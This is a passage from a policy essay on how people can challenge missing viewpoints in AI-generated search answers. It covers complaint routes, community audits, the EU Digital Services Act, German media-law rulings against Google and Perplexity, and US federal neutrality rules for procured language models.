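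No answer system is known to offer such a procedure, and even people with a strong legal claim have had trouble finding the right place to complain. A Munich court judgment in the Bavarian state's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2026) describes a complaint about the text of an AI Overview. The complainants' lawyers sent Google a letter, also by email, on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to another channel, so they had to submit the complaint again. A court could assess their claim because they alleged that specific statements were false, whereas a group whose view is merely left out has no false statement to challenge.

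An appeal form may not satisfy people. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several forms of appeal against automated content moderation and found that none made people see the decisions as fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. In their written appeals, people disputed the purpose of the moderation and the use of automation as well as the decision. The experiment measured perceptions, not whether appeals corrected mistakes, but it supports letting complainants challenge the baseline used to judge an answer's balance.

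### Audits by communities and volunteers

People without technical training can collect useful evidence if they have the right tools. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (*End-User Audits*, 2022) built software for auditing Perspective, a Google tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Each participant rated a few comments. The software then predicted how that person would rate many more and showed where Perspective's scores differed. Within 30 minutes, the 17 participants found problems that experts had already reported and others that had received little attention, such as high toxicity scores for slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed.

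An association could audit an answer system in much the same way, by listing the views and reasons it expects, labelling a sample of answers and having a model label the rest. The association could easily recognise its own arguments but might not notice when other people's were missing. Its members may also disagree with each other. Some Deaf adults, for example, are glad to have implants. Separate audits by several communities would deal with both problems better than one audit by a group that claims to represent everyone.

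Volunteers can also donate data. Before Germany's 2017 federal election, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based non-profit, and university researchers asked people to install a browser plug-in that searched Google for the same 16 parties and politicians at set times. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig report in *What did you see?* (2019) that the results differed little between users, which is evidence against strong filter bubbles in those searches. Because the plug-in chose the queries, volunteers did not have to reveal their own searches, but the method can't show what happens when people write slanted questions. To study whether answers confirm users' beliefs, researchers would need volunteers to donate real questions and should let them delete any they want to keep private.

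### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these risks include harm to media pluralism, so an assessment should cover how a system selects and cites sources. The audit checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act. Neither the assessment nor the audit gives a group the right to have its view included in an answer.

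Google Search has been in this tier since 2023, and the duties very probably extend to AI Overviews. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports the European Commission's position that large AI models can fall under the Act if they are built into a service it has already designated. *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), a legal opinion for Germany's media authorities, concludes that Google Search remains a search engine when it adds AI answers, because it still crawls, ranks and links to websites. According to AlgorithmWatch, Google says it has carried out the required risk assessments for AI Overviews, but outsiders can't see the details.

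ChatGPT entered the same tier on 31 August 2026. The three services named in the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* have four months to comply, so the duties apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but that the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. They argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, answers that ChatGPT generates without searching could escape scrutiny, even though nobody can list their sources.

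Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. Article 40(12) gives a wider group, including researchers at non-profits, access to data that is already public on the service. Access to public data may yield little from ChatGPT, because most of its answers are visible only to the user who asked. Reddit's designation could help more, because Reddit has offered no research access to its AI answers and will now have to consider requests from vetted researchers.

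The first route opened in October 2025. That week, AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests, which asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. The answer would help establish whether overviews threaten publishers' income, but not which views the overviews leave out.

By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications under the new rules, most of them for data from social media platforms, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*. Researchers must show that the data they want is necessary and proportionate, which *Seeing in the dark* points out is difficult when they don't know what data a company holds. A researcher who has never seen a retrieval log would struggle to specify which fields a study needs. A public list of the records each company keeps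 would help.

### German media law and the publishers' complaints

In September 2025 an alliance of German media and digital organisations complained to the Federal Network Agency, Germany's DSA regulator, that Google's AI Overviews break the Act (Brooker, 2025, *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*). heise online's *AI summaries* lists journalists' and publishers' associations and AlgorithmWatch among the supporters. The alliance argued, among other things, that outsiders cannot see how the technology works.

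Germany's media authorities have since acted under a different law, the State Media Treaty. On 14 July 2026 their joint commission, ZAK, announced rulings against Google and the AI search company Perplexity. The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* reports that the commission accused Google of lacking transparency and of discriminating against journalistic sites by placing its own summaries above links to them. It faulted Perplexity for missing disclosures and having no representative in Germany. The rulings took effect immediately, but Google said it would appeal and that its summaries help users discover new content, according to Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*.

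The commission treats an AI answer as the company's own content, and the links beside it as a service that affects whether people find other sites. Classifying the answer this way makes the company responsible for what it states, because the DSA's liability shield covers only material that users supply. But Oster and Busch warn that the Act's complaint procedures are designed for platforms handling other people's content, so they fit poorly when the company wrote the text itself. A Deaf association could therefore find that Google is fully responsible for an answer but has no duty to run a complaints process for it.

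Oster and Busch propose a new legal category for AI search engines. Companies would have to name and link their sources, disclose how they select and rank them, and treat journalistic sites without discrimination. They would also have to make especially trustworthy providers easy to find. The duties to name sources and disclose how they are chosen would help anyone looking for a missing view. The duty to make trustworthy providers easy to find could work against a small association if regulators reserve the label "trustworthy" for established media.

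Publishers have also turned to competition law. The Independent Publishers Alliance filed an EU complaint about AI Overviews on 30 June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Publisher group files EU antitrust complaint against Google over AI Overviews* (2025). The European Publishers Council filed another in February 2026, and its chairman objected to Google taking content without consent or fair payment, according to Business Recorder's *Google hit by European publishers' complaint to EU over AI Overviews*. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI summaries. These measures could help pay for the reporting that answers depend on, but publishers that opt out also remove their views from the summaries.

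### Neutrality in US government contracts

The US government has addressed balance through its own purchases of AI. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's text, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), lets suppliers satisfy the second principle by disclosing documents such as the hidden instructions they give the model. The order creates no rights that members of the public could enforce in court.

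The Office of Management and Budget followed in December with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). This guidance requires agencies to request a usage policy, a summary of the model and its tests, user guides and a channel for feedback, which can be a general inbox. For some uses, agencies may also ask for results of political bias tests or for features that show where an answer came from. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to set up a way for their own staff to report biased outputs. The guidance expires two years after issue unless the office extends it.

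The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) sets out a contract clause with most parts of a complaints procedure. The supplier must test for bias, let users report problems, sort and address the reports, and correct systematic bias at its own expense. If it doesn't do so within a set period, the department can withhold payment, suspend features or end the contract. Only the government can use these remedies, and only for AI it has bought, so they don't protect people who use the public version of the same model.

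The clause is also stricter than the order. The order forbids developers to encode bias intentionally, whereas the clause forbids a system to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Under a literal reading of the clause, an answer that rejects a link between vaccines and autism disfavours a viewpoint. The truth-seeking principle requires that answer, but the clause doesn't specify which principle prevails.

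The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has written its own contract terms. Technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to the neutrality principles in a revised draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The agency issued its terms on 1 October 2026 with some of the changes industry had requested, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives their effective date as 19 October. Regardless of what those terms contain, the budget office's guidance requires agencies to include neutrality requirements in new contracts.

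### Objections to imposed balance

A government that can require balance can also decide what counts as bias. The US order requires neutrality but calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and lists systemic racism as an objectionable concept. An official could use the order to challenge an answer that reports Black patients' accounts of discrimination. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups warned that the General Services Administration's draft would let the government use its own benchmarks to test models against standards it had not defined. Developers might then adjust their models to suit whichever administration is in power.

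Governments can also influence search by cooperating with companies. *ZAK objects to cooperation between Google and German Health Ministry* (Ukrow, 2021) describes how German media authorities objected in 2021 to an arrangement between Google and the federal health ministry over an online health portal. Regulators who are independent of ministers offer some protection. The law could also require companies to publish a baseline and test results without prescribing the baseline. A company could then adopt a narrow baseline and follow it without breaking any rule, but critics could see the baseline and challenge it. That risk seems preferable to letting officials write the list of acceptable views.

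Organised groups could flood a complaints system, and a tobacco company can pay for a more polished complaint than a patients' group. Reviewers should therefore ignore the number of complaints and ask who holds the view, what reasons they give and whether evidence can settle the question. Complainants should have to disclose who funds them. Small groups may struggle to document their case, so reviewers need a budget to run the tests for them.

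Publishing ranking rules would help marketers who write pages for AI systems to pick up, and companies regard the rules as trade secrets. Auditors can do much of their work without them, for example by using a list of the documents a system passed over. Such a list reveals far less than the ranking formula, although a competitor with enough lists could infer part of it. When auditors do need the rules, they can examine them in confidence. The US guidance similarly tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where practicable. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes an exemption for trade secrets in the draft contract terms. If companies can decide for themselves what the exemption covers, they could use it to withhold the logs too.

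Measuring whose views are missing can invade people's privacy. To check whether Deaf adults' posts reach an answer, an auditor might have a model guess which posts were written by deaf people. Some guesses would be wrong, and correct ones could expose people who had told only a small forum. Auditors can avoid most of these problems by labelling the view in a post instead of its author, and by relying on what authors state about themselves or on the community where they posted. This makes the audit less precise, because hearing people also argue for sign language. Attributing quotes carries a similar risk, since someone who described a painful childhood to a few hundred readers may not want an answer system to quote it to millions.

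The cost of an audit depends mostly on human work. Asking 500 contested questions in five wordings each, with ten runs per wording, would produce 25,000 answers, fewer than the 30,000 that three researchers collected from Reddit Answers. At ten sentences per answer, a model would have to label 250,000 sentences. Checking 2% of those labels by hand, at half a minute each, would take about 42 hours. Drawing up the lists of views would take much longer, 1,000 days of work if two people spent a day on each question. Google or OpenAI could easily pay for that, but a small company could not, which is a good reason to follow the DSA and put the heaviest duties on the largest services.
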